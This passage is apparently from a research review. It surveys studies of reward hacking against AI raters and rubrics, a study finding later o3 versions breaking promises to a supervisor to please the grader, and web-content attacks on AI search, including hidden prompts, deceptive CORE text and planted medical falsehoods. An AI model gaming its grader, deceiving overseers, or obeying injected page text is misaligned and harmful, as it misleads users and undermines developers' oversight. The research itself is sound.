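Here d is the distance from the starting model's behavior, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly errors offset that improvement. By this formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. The formula was based on up to 1,000 answers per question and still held at 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Errors that follow a bell curve, as in the example of the editor's top comment, wouldn't cause such a fall.

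### School mathematics, where the truth is known

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program checked the answers. In others, a small AI rater, which was given the correct answer, scored them from 1 to 5. With the smaller model, the rater's scores climbed steeply while real accuracy peaked early. The model had learned to fill its answers with brackets and new HTML tags that inflated the rater's scores.

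With the AI rater's rewards, the smaller model ended up solving 21% of test problems, compared with 52% when the program supplied the rewards. The larger model had solved 37.5% before training. The program's rewards raised that to 73%, and the AI rater's rewards reduced it to 2%. The larger model's figures come from single runs, so the drop might not always be this large. But the rater rewarded nonsense even though an answer key was available.

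### Which flaws a model exploits first

That rater was tiny by current standards, but *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that accuracy alone doesn't make a rater safe to optimize against. The experiments also used mathematics problems with known answers, and some of the raters accepted answers with no content, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

A model can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the rater accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiplied the production rate by the acceptance rate. If 2% of a model's answers are a lone bracket and the rater accepts a lone bracket 60% of the time, a training step with 256 answers rewards the trick about three times (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). A trick that makes up only 0.5% of the answers is rewarded about once per step, even if the rater accepts it 90% of the time. The model came to exploit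 the rater in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the trick that had the highest product. In only 6 of those runs did it start with the trick that had the highest acceptance rate.

The rater that does better in an ordinary agreement study can be easier to fool. One rater was 97.9% accurate in ordinary tests, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, however, the trained model exploited the more accurate rater in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate rater accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one.

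The model used exploits only on hard problems, which it at first solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training software measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is from the group's average. If only one of eight answers earns a reward, that reward is 2.5 standard deviations above average, but if six do, each reward is only 0.5 above. On a hard problem, a trick is often the only answer that earns a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

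The experiment makes exploitation look easier than it usually is, because Lyu and colleagues first taught the model the tricks. Without that teaching, the model produced them in 19 of 174,760 answers and exploited nothing within 300 training steps. But once a model knows several tricks, blocking one doesn't help for long. In all four runs where the researchers blocked one by rule, the model exploited another.

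### Medical and scientific answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as the standard of quality for open-ended questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, with two runs for each subject. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in one run, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B supplied them in the other. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

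With GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the training rater's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as rater | GPT-OSS-120B as rater |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: new credits the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
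| Science: new credits the panel rejected | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The percentages could have risen even if the model wasn't finding more tricks, because a noisy rater credits some criteria by mistake in every period. If it made 64 such mistakes each time while the number of deserved new credits fell from 100 to 34, the rejected share would rise from 39% to 65%. Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, are clearer evidence of harm. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini started at about 0.23, peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. Training still helped overall, but the model lost about a quarter of its gain while its reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.316 and didn't decline.

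The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. The rater gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, inferred something the answer didn't say, or accepted a related topic in place of a specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in almost the same proportions. Both raters came from OpenAI, so raters from different companies might have less similar weaknesses.

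A rater that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The model therefore gained much more from adding material than from removing errors.

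The panel's instructions partly explain why its verdict changed. Without the rubrics, it had to score conciseness and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. The accuracy scale was also based on the number of false claims, so the trained model's answers, which were almost three times as long, would score lower even with the same error rate. But more false claims also leave a patient who acts on the answer worse off, so the instructions don't fully account for the problem.

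### Biases planted on purpose

Real raters have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time, again treating a score as quality plus bias plus noise. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions, with Qwen3.5-27B scoring each answer against its rubric. They then added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained certain words, blessed the reader, praised itself or followed a rigid format.

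The table shows the step at which exploitation began and the trained model's score on a separate test of the same skill (IFBench for instruction following, HealthBench for health).

| Planted bias | Instructions: start of exploitation | Instructions: test score | Health: start of exploitation | Health: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 31.7 | | 42.8 |
| None | | 33.3 | | 47.4 |
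| Certain words | 116 | 27.3 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessings | Not exploited | | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Rigid format | 301 | 27.3 | Not exploited | |

In all six cases of exploitation, the biased reward kept climbing while the rubric score leveled off or fell, and the test score ended below that of a model trained without the bias. In four of the six, the test score also ended below the untrained model's. The IFBench results are especially useful because the test's instructions can be verified without relying on another AI rater.

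The model found a bias sooner when the feature the rater favored was already more common in good answers. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit the bias toward it. A developer who watched only the first 300 steps would have thought the rater was safe. If the pattern holds for debate quality, a bias toward anecdotes or long comments could be among the first that a model exploits, because both often accompany real reasons.

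The planted bonus was large, and real biases are probably weaker. Wang and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and the model found the biases in the same order each time.

Optimization can exploit a rater's bias without changing the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise an AI rater's score. The software detected that the rater gave great weight to certain keywords, so it made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The developers had adjusted the rater until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 examples, but it agreed on only 52% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the first 15, it agreed on 41% of the other 39.

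### Questions that have no honest answer

Language models often write the rubrics too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rubrics reward honesty when a question can't be answered from the evidence supplied. One task asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents Covid. The documents reported no trials on prevention, so the honest answer was that the probability couldn't be derived from them. But a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%," on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric gave 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

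The benchmark has 169 impossible tasks and 48 similar ones that have answers. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the impossible tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer alongside an honest one. The dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric.

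Telling the rubric writers to reward faithfulness to the evidence reduced exploitation on 45 difficult tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Rubrics based on a prepared statement of what the evidence supports were never exploited on those tasks. But someone had to work out the honest answer before writing that statement, which is the work a rater is supposed to save.

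Qin and colleagues didn't train a model against these rubrics. A model in training usually can't read its rubric, so it might miss some of these weaknesses. It also gets many thousands of attempts, while the attacker wrote one answer for each rubric.

### When the standard is another AI rater

Many of these results depend on the assumption that a stronger AI rater can identify good answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this assumption on answers that medical experts had graded. The three panel models each had an F1 of 80 to 81 against the experts' grades, averaged over "pass" and "fail" verdicts, compared with 80 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76 for GPT-4o-mini. The panel was therefore not clearly the better judge when it rejected credit that GPT-OSS-120B had given. GPT-4o-mini was worse, but by less than its disagreement with the panel suggests. However, the test used ordinary GPT-4 answers, not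 answers from a model trained to satisfy a rater.

The measured exploitation rate can depend heavily on the standard used to decide whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the model that made this decision. The rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates from studies with different standards are therefore hard to compare.

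Trends in a stronger rater's scores are more trustworthy than their levels. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would make the stronger rater score every version of a model too high or too low, but couldn't make its scores fall while the training rater's scores rise. They acknowledge that the argument fails if the stronger rater's errors change as the answers change. For example, a rater that unfairly penalizes long answers would give lower scores as answers grew longer.

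Comparing the two raters also can't reveal a bias they share, such as overrating a confident tone, because both scores will rise as the model learns to sound confident. The mathematics experiments avoid this problem because the correct answers are known. For a chatbot meant to improve wellbeing, researchers could ask users some weeks later how they are doing, but this takes much longer than a training step.

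### Stronger raters, penalties and early stopping

Using GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.3 to 1.0 points on the seven-point scale for medicine, and from 1.7 to 0.3 for science, as judged by the panel without rubrics. In both subjects, however, the panel still preferred the original model more often than the trained one.

Several raters together should be harder to exploit than one if their mistakes differ. *Helping or Herding?*, an earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite, concluded that combining reward models reduces exploitation without eliminating it. The benefit is smaller when the raters share weaknesses, and each additional rater adds to the cost.

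Developers can also penalize a model for drifting from its starting point, where the rater's scores are more trustworthy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, this had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Ackermann and colleagues compared the penalty with gradient regularization, which favors models whose scores change little when their parameters change slightly. They argue that tricks such as stray brackets often earn high scores over a narrower range of parameter values than good answers do. The table shows the share of mathematics problems solved after training with the AI rater.

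| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Drift penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Answer-checking program, no protection | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Gradient regularization recovered most of the performance lost to the AI rater's mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could fail if a rater consistently overrates a wide range of bad answers. A preference for long answers might be such a case, since a slightly shorter answer would score almost as well.

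Stopping training at the right time would also help, but the training score doesn't show when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no second rater. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. This difference shrank as the model learned the rubric's criteria, and it closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the training rater, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. But it measures only how well a model has learned the rubric, so it can't detect flaws in the rubric itself.

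Wang and colleagues instead had an AI agent search training records for signs of exploitation. The best version of the agent was off by an average of 20 steps across six runs. All six contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Changing the rubric

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes against rubrics, randomly ignoring 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step so that the models had no fixed target. For example, an answer that opens with a neat list to satisfy "well organized" would earn credit for the list only some of the time. Within each step, they scored all answers to a question on the same criteria, so the rewards remained comparable.

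Ignoring half of the criteria slowed the decline in the largest model's score on scientific questions but did not stop it. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53% by step 600, compared with a peak of 67.5% and a fall to about 46% when no criteria were ignored. Over the last 200 steps, ignoring criteria raised the average score by 7 points for science but only 2 for medicine. Using all the criteria and stopping at the peak would have produced a better result than ignoring half of them and training to the end, though finding the peak requires the expensive rater.

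It isn't clear why ignoring criteria works. Yang and colleagues show that it barely changes an answer's average advantage over others, so the benefit presumably comes from the added randomness, which is greatest for answers that depend on a single criterion. Ignoring similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-copy of an ignored criterion could keep rewarding the same trick. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

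Developers can also repair rubrics before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that it is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, a rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the agents added a criterion.

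Repeating this for up to seven rounds produced rubrics that picked the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. When the researchers trained three small models with different rubrics, these gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The evidence that the repairs reduce exploitation is indirect, mainly that the gains persisted after the researchers adjusted for length and style, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Mistakes by the agent that confirms bad answers can also end up in the rubric.

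### Models that follow their grader

Most of these remedies try to remove tricks that a model has stumbled on. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The researchers worked at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

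A model that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on invented documents that taught it that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They taught another copy the reverse in the same way. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

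| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on style choices such as quotation marks, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. Training another OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

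The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and the invented documents affected the model in other ways. In the earlier version, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The run also didn't test rubric-based training. But repairing rubrics would be less effective against a model that follows its grader, because the model could adapt to each new rubric as soon as it worked out what the rubric rewarded. It could also score well on a separate safety test if it could predict what that test's grader would reward.

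## Audits and experiments on web content written for AI search systems

Unlike the writers in the field experiments on social media, companies that want customers from AI search know that a model will judge their pages, and they can revise and retest a page as often as they like.

When someone asks ChatGPT or Google's Gemini for the best bicycle light for winter commuting, the system turns the question into web searches that return dozens of passages. Ranking software keeps perhaps a dozen of the most relevant. A language model then selects which passages to rely on and which lights to recommend, and writes an answer that cites a few pages. Its recommendation is an AI rating of quality that can affect sales, although it rarely includes a score.

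Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or altering web content so that AI search systems select, rank or cite it, and it is already an industry. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes firms such as Profound and AirOps, which repeatedly query live AI search systems and record which brands and pages appear in the answers. The firms then publish new material on the client's site and on outside platforms such as Reddit.

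### From nine edits to learned preferences

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced GEO to researchers in a 2024 paper. They had a language model rewrite web pages, for example by adding statistics, quotations or citations, simplifying the language, or repeating keywords. They measured each page's visibility, mainly as the share of an answer's words in sentences that cite the page. If sentences citing the bicycle-light company's page make up 50 words of a 200-word answer, the page's visibility is 25%. A second version also accounts for where those words appear in the answer. Researchers still use the paper's test questions, known as GEO-bench.

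In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried nine of these edits on a small Gemini model that read five pages per question. Unedited pages had an average visibility of 19%. Repeating keywords, an old trick for ordinary search engines, lowered it to 18%. Adding statistics made almost no difference, while adding quotations raised it to 23%. The most effective edit, which only made the writing more fluent, raised it to 24%.

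Their own method, AutoGEO, finds rules for making pages more visible in a search system's answers. For each question, it takes the two pages that differ most in visibility and has a language model explain the difference. It then merges thousands of explanations into a list of rules, such as covering every key aspect of a topic. Rewriting pages by these rules raised visibility to 35% on the same questions and from 20% to 44% on a set of research questions. Wu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to do the rewriting, with visibility as part of its reward. Its pages reached 39% on the research questions at less than 1% of the cost. Outsiders can therefore train a model to write for a search company's AI rater without the company's help.

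Wu and colleagues report that these gains don't make the search system less useful. With Gemini, the answers' clarity, insight and faithfulness to sources mostly stayed the same or improved slightly. But with an older Claude model, one measure of faithfulness fell from 96.5% to 85.0% on the research questions. These measures apply to the system's answers, so they don't establish that the rewritten pages were accurate.

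Only one of the five pages changed in each test. Visibility is a share of the answer, so if all five publishers used AutoGEO, they couldn't all rise from 20% to 44%. Readers would benefit from this competition among publishers only if it made the pages better.

### Evidence, style and deception

The bicycle-light company could publish a laboratory test of its battery, which would help shoppers. It could also rewrite its existing claims in a more confident tone, which would tell shoppers nothing, or invent an award, which would mislead them. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) argues that optimization and manipulation work by the same mechanism and differ in intent. This makes them hard for an AI rater to tell apart, since an invented test result can look exactly like a real one.

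Automated rewriting that adds evidence can also easily make content deceptive. A model told to add statistics to a product description usually has no new measurements to add. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this edit to 80 descriptions, using instructions that allowed hypothetical data. A program that compared the results with the products' specifications flagged all 80 for unsupported numbers, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention."

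CORE, described in *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is one of the most effective methods for raising a product's rank. A language model drafts extra text arguing for a product, checks how the search model ranks it, and revises the text until the rank improves. In one version, the text imitates a review by a customer who compared the alternatives, which is deceptive even if every stated feature is real. Jin and colleagues tested CORE on the last product in ten-product lists from Amazon's search. The four search models almost never moved that product into the top five without the added text, but ranked it first in 80% of trials with the best version of CORE.

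Kong and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CORE, then tested it on live web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product for each, with identical specifications and prices within 0.2% of a base price. One version had a plain description and reviews, and each of the other five used a different GEO method. The table shows the average position of four versions. Positions run from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), so a rater with no preference would average 3.5. E-GEO rewrites descriptions with a prompt tuned to improve rankings. Claude read the text directly, while the other three systems opened the web pages.

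| | Plain version | E-GEO | Added statistics | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Grok | 5.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Because the products were the same, these preferences can only reflect the text and the tiny price differences. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ranked the plain version last on average, below even the version with invented statistics. Claude ranked the plain version above all the others except E-GEO's rewrites, which it ranked equally. Claude's ranking is no more correct than the others, since no version was a better product, but a search system with its preferences would give sellers much less reason to add invented numbers or persuasive arguments. Jin and colleagues had found an earlier model, Claude 4, especially easy to influence with CORE. The newer model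 may have overcome this weakness, although the two tests differed in other ways.

Some of the live results are fragile. Kong and colleagues tuned CORE's text using ChatGPT's own rankings, which gave it an advantage on ChatGPT. On Gemini, with identical prices and the links in random order, CORE came first for 82.5% of brands. It came first for only 24% when its link was always last and 29% when its link was always first. Link order can hardly explain why the rate was far higher with random order than in either of these cases, so something else may have changed between the runs. The researchers also told each system which pages to read, so the study doesn't test whether the systems would have found them in an ordinary search.

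### Comparing and detecting manipulation

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods on the same 729 items, most of them products, in *GEO-BENCH*, a benchmark unrelated to Aggarwal's similarly named set of questions. When they rescored one method's texts with a common prompt and shuffled product lists, the method's average gain fell to a fifth of what its own evaluation program had reported.

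The table gives results for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The second column converts the average gain into places in a list of ten. The researchers measured detectability with a list of promotional words and an AI rater, which judged whether a description was meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer.

| Change to the description | Places gained | Ranked first | Flagged by AI rater | Flagged by word list |
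|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Text tested repeatedly against the ranking model | 1.6 | 32% | 60% | 44% |
| Several style changes combined | 1.1 | 31% | 31% | 74% |
| Added quotations | 0.9 | 23% | 76% | 40% |
| Added statistics | 0.8 | 18% | 74% | 19% |
| More authoritative tone | 0.7 | 18% | 10% | 31% |

The gains are smaller than one would expect from CORE's 80%, but a seller can get most of them without special access. Garbled text computed from the ranking model's internal numbers moved products up by less than a third of a place, and simple rewrites did better.

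Qwen2.5-14B ranked products and, in a separate task, scored their descriptions for signs of manipulation. It gave a description with added quotations a higher suspicion score than an unedited one 98% of the time, yet it ranked products with added quotations about 1.3 places higher. A model can therefore rank a product higher because of a feature that it would score as suspicious in a separate check. A search company could add such a check, but it would wrongly flag some honest pages and miss many effective edits. An authoritative tone is especially hard to police because honest experts also write that way.

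The models in this benchmark were small or old, and no person judged whether the edits made the descriptions more useful. A flagged quotation could be genuine and relevant. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) warns that strict filters against promotion may penalize small publishers for honestly describing their products, while lax ones favor whoever can produce the most content.

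### The sellers' dilemma

Sellers who dislike manipulation may still feel forced to use it, because it can greatly increase how often an AI system recommends a product. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) created web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose among these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. Some of the pages contained text addressed to the model, which the researchers could hide from human visitors. This text raised Copilot's recommendation rate for an invented camera from 34% to 59%, slightly above the real cameras' 58%.

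Suppose 100 shoppers ask an AI search system about bicycle lights, and only two companies, A and B, sell them. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives A's sales first and B's second.

| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 40, 40 | 15, 60 |
| A manipulates | 60, 15 | 25, 25 |

If B is honest, A can raise its sales from 40 to 60 by manipulating. If B manipulates, A still does better by manipulating, with 25 sales instead of 15. B has the same incentives, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both manipulate and sell 25 lights each, although both would have sold 40 if they had stayed honest. Total sales fall because the system may refuse to recommend either light, or shoppers may stop trusting its recommendations.

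Nestaas and colleagues found a similar pattern with four competing listings. Sellers who manipulated their listings usually did better than those who didn't, but when every seller did so, all of them lost recommendations. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several pages were manipulated.

The incentive to manipulate may be slightly weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers' charts appear to show how much each additional seller gains by starting to manipulate, and the fourth seller loses on both Copilot and Claude. If so, the last honest seller would do better to stay honest, even though the manipulators would still get more recommendations. Shoppers would hardly benefit, because three of the four pages would already be manipulated.

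Suppose the search company catches a manipulated page with probability *p* and removes it, so the seller sells nothing. Against an honest rival, a manipulator then sells 60 × (1 − *p*) lights on average, which is less than 40 once *p* exceeds one-third. Above that rate, two sellers who expect each other to be honest would have no reason to cheat. A long ban would deter them at a lower detection rate, but it would also do more harm to an honest seller flagged by mistake.

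### False claims on well-written pages

Methods that make an AI search system recommend the wrong bicycle light can also spread medical falsehoods, which can do more harm. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026), published in *eSecurity Planet*, describes a test by Lasso Security, which sells AI security products. Its researchers built a realistic gluten-free recipe website that falsely claimed colloidal silver could heal celiac disease. They also invented articles that endorsed the claim.

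With the most effective combination of techniques, Llama 4 Maverick promoted the claim in 98% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 84%. Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted. The models that promoted the claim often treated repetition across several sites as independent confirmation, although one group had written all the sites. Human readers often rely on repetition too, and it is normally a sensible sign of credibility.

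*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) studied the problem more systematically, using 247 questions from Aggarwal's GEO-bench. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced two rewrites of one of five web pages. One optimized the page but kept its facts, and the other also inserted a false claim. Three openly available models then answered the question using the five pages. With the second rewrite, the false claim succeeded 56% of the time on average, where an answer counted as half a success if it hedged or also gave the truth.

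An AI rater also scored these answers for relevance, completeness and clarity. They averaged 4.49 out of 5, even though more than half of the attacks had succeeded. A company that tracked only these qualities would have missed the successful attacks, because the score was not designed to measure accuracy.

The experiment doesn't show how much the optimization contributed, because the researchers never tested the same false claims on pages that hadn't been optimized. The models might have repeated many of the claims anyway. The researchers also kept only rewrites that passed checks for naturalness and other signs of quality, so the success rate applies to unusually polished attacks. Of the false versions, 27% passed these checks, compared with 60% of the truthful ones.

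Three existing safety filters reduced the attacks' success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points. Two of them detect harmful content such as threats or dangerous instructions, which a calm, well-organized falsehood doesn't contain. A small detector that the researchers trained on pairs of honest and false rewrites cut the success rate to 29% and hardly changed the answers' quality scores. It also worked on rewrites by GPT-5.5. But it flags passages that resemble earlier attacks without checking whether their claims are true, so an attacker who could test pages against it might learn to write falsehoods it doesn't flag.

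### How much of the web is optimized

Published incidents show that manipulation also happens outside laboratories. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links whose hidden prompts steered assistants toward recommending particular companies. They also cite an entry in the OECD's incident database about AI models in China that allegedly recommended fictitious or poor products after similar manipulation. These cases don't show how common the practice is.

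In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this. Nobody knows which live pages are optimized, so they first built GEOFlagBench, a collection of 3,200 texts already known to be optimized or not. It has 1,200 ordinary texts, some written by people and some written or polished by AI, and 2,000 that people or AI had optimized in various ways.

General-purpose models were unreliable at detecting optimized texts. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognized 99% of the texts optimized by one heavy-handed method but only 4% of those optimized by people. A commercial detector of AI writing performed well overall, but its published error rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 81% of ordinary AI-written texts, so it was mostly detecting AI authorship rather than optimization.

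Chu and colleagues therefore trained a detector on pairs of texts so that its score would rise when an edit optimized a text but stay about the same when AI only polished the grammar and phrasing. They then applied it to pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real users' queries. The detector flagged 8.9% of the 10,095 pages they could read in July 2026. For the same queries, the flagged share was 1.4 percentage points higher for Gemini than for ordinary Google Search. The detector flagged none of the 613 Wikipedia pages but 11 of the 54 from Amazon.

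The share of flagged pages also rose, from 7.0% of those last modified in 2024 to 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. Part of this increase could come from the spread of AI writing, because the benchmark results imply that the new detector wrongly flags about 12% of ordinary AI-written pages but fewer than 1% of pages originally written by people. Even if every page from 2026 were AI-written and none were optimized, though, the detector would flag only about 12% of them, so optimization has probably become more common. However, only a fifth of the pages listed a usable modification date, and live pages may differ from those in the benchmark.

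An optimized page isn't necessarily deceptive. Chu and colleagues found that 69% of the citations on flagged pages were hard to verify, mostly because they led to sources with little editorial accountability. They didn't examine citations on the other pages, so this figure doesn't show that optimized pages use worse sources.

### Proposals and responses

Wen and colleagues want search companies to show users why a source was chosen and let them see an answer based on different evidence. They also propose labels for commercial influence, penalties for covert promotion, and regular outside audits. An auditor would ask the same questions for weeks and record which products and websites appear, at an estimated cost of $50 to $300. An audit needs many versions of each question because, in a small test they ran, rewording a question changed the websites that Gemini models cited in every case.

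One objection is that citations already let users check an answer. Wen and colleagues reply that users can see the sources the system chose but not the ones it rejected. Another objection is that labels would often be wrong and could make people distrust honest pages, so they would use only clear signals, such as affiliate links or code that marks a page as sponsored.

That would reduce false alarms, but the labels would mainly apply to companies that are open about their commercial interests. A firm that plants favorable comments on a forum wouldn't mark them as sponsored. Labels could then reward concealment, a danger Wen and colleagues themselves identify. Audits and penalties are better suited to covert promotion because they don't depend on sellers' honesty.

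Search companies have tried to stop some kinds of optimization while encouraging others. After Nestaas and colleagues reported their findings in March 2024, Microsoft acknowledged the problem and added protections to Bing. For ordinary search, Google recommends practices such as descriptive web addresses but forbids keyword stuffing. Amazon tells sellers that they can write more effective listings if they understand how its AI shopping assistant interprets product information. This advice can lead to clearer descriptions, but it also makes sellers aware that they are writing for an AI rater.

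## Audits and experiments on research papers written for AI reviewers

Researchers want reviewers to find their papers sound and important, and some reviewers now use AI. Researchers can therefore show a draft to a model and change whatever lowers its score, as companies can with web pages written for AI search.

### Why research quality is hard to score

The quality of a research paper may take years to become clear. An error in the code may stay hidden until someone tries to repeat the work, and a paper's importance depends on what others later build on it.

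Human reviewers often disagree. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. It also cites an analysis that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers. Leaving out the rejected papers lowers the correlation, but the scores still didn't predict which accepted papers would be cited most.

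Agreement with human scores is therefore a weak test of an AI reviewer, and the results vary. On 60 papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, Baumann, Pei and colleagues found that AI scores correlated at 0.15 with human scores and at 0.49 with one another. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that AI scores correlate with human scores about as well as human scores correlate with each other. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 71% of the time. Human reviewers did so 82% of the time in Baumann, Pei and colleagues' data, but the comparison favors them because their scores help determine which papers a conference accepts.

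A more direct test is whether an AI reviewer notices broken reasoning. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes an experiment in which Dycke and Gurevych edited 133 accepted papers. Some edits removed support that a paper's conclusions depended on, and others made only surface changes. The AI reviewers' scores didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. In another study the survey describes, 45 scientists judged individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and support, compared with 48% for the top-rated human review, although its criticisms were less often correct. An AI review can therefore give editors useful points to check even if its score is unreliable.

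### Official and unofficial use

Some conferences use AI reviews in this limited way. In its 2026 reviewing cycle, the AI conference AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers a labeled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside the human reviews. ICLR had earlier tested an AI system that suggested improvements to reviewers' reports, and 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reports.

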